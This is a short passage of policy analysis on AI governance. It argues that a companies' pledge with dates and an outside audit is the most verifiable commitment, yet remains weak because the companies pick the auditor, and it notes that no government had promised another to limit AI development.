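The companies' pledge is the closest of these to a verifiable commitment because only it has dates and an outside check. But the companies hire the auditor, and they could meet every deadline while training larger models than before. No government had promised another that it would limit AI development, so a foreign inspector would have had no violation to look for.
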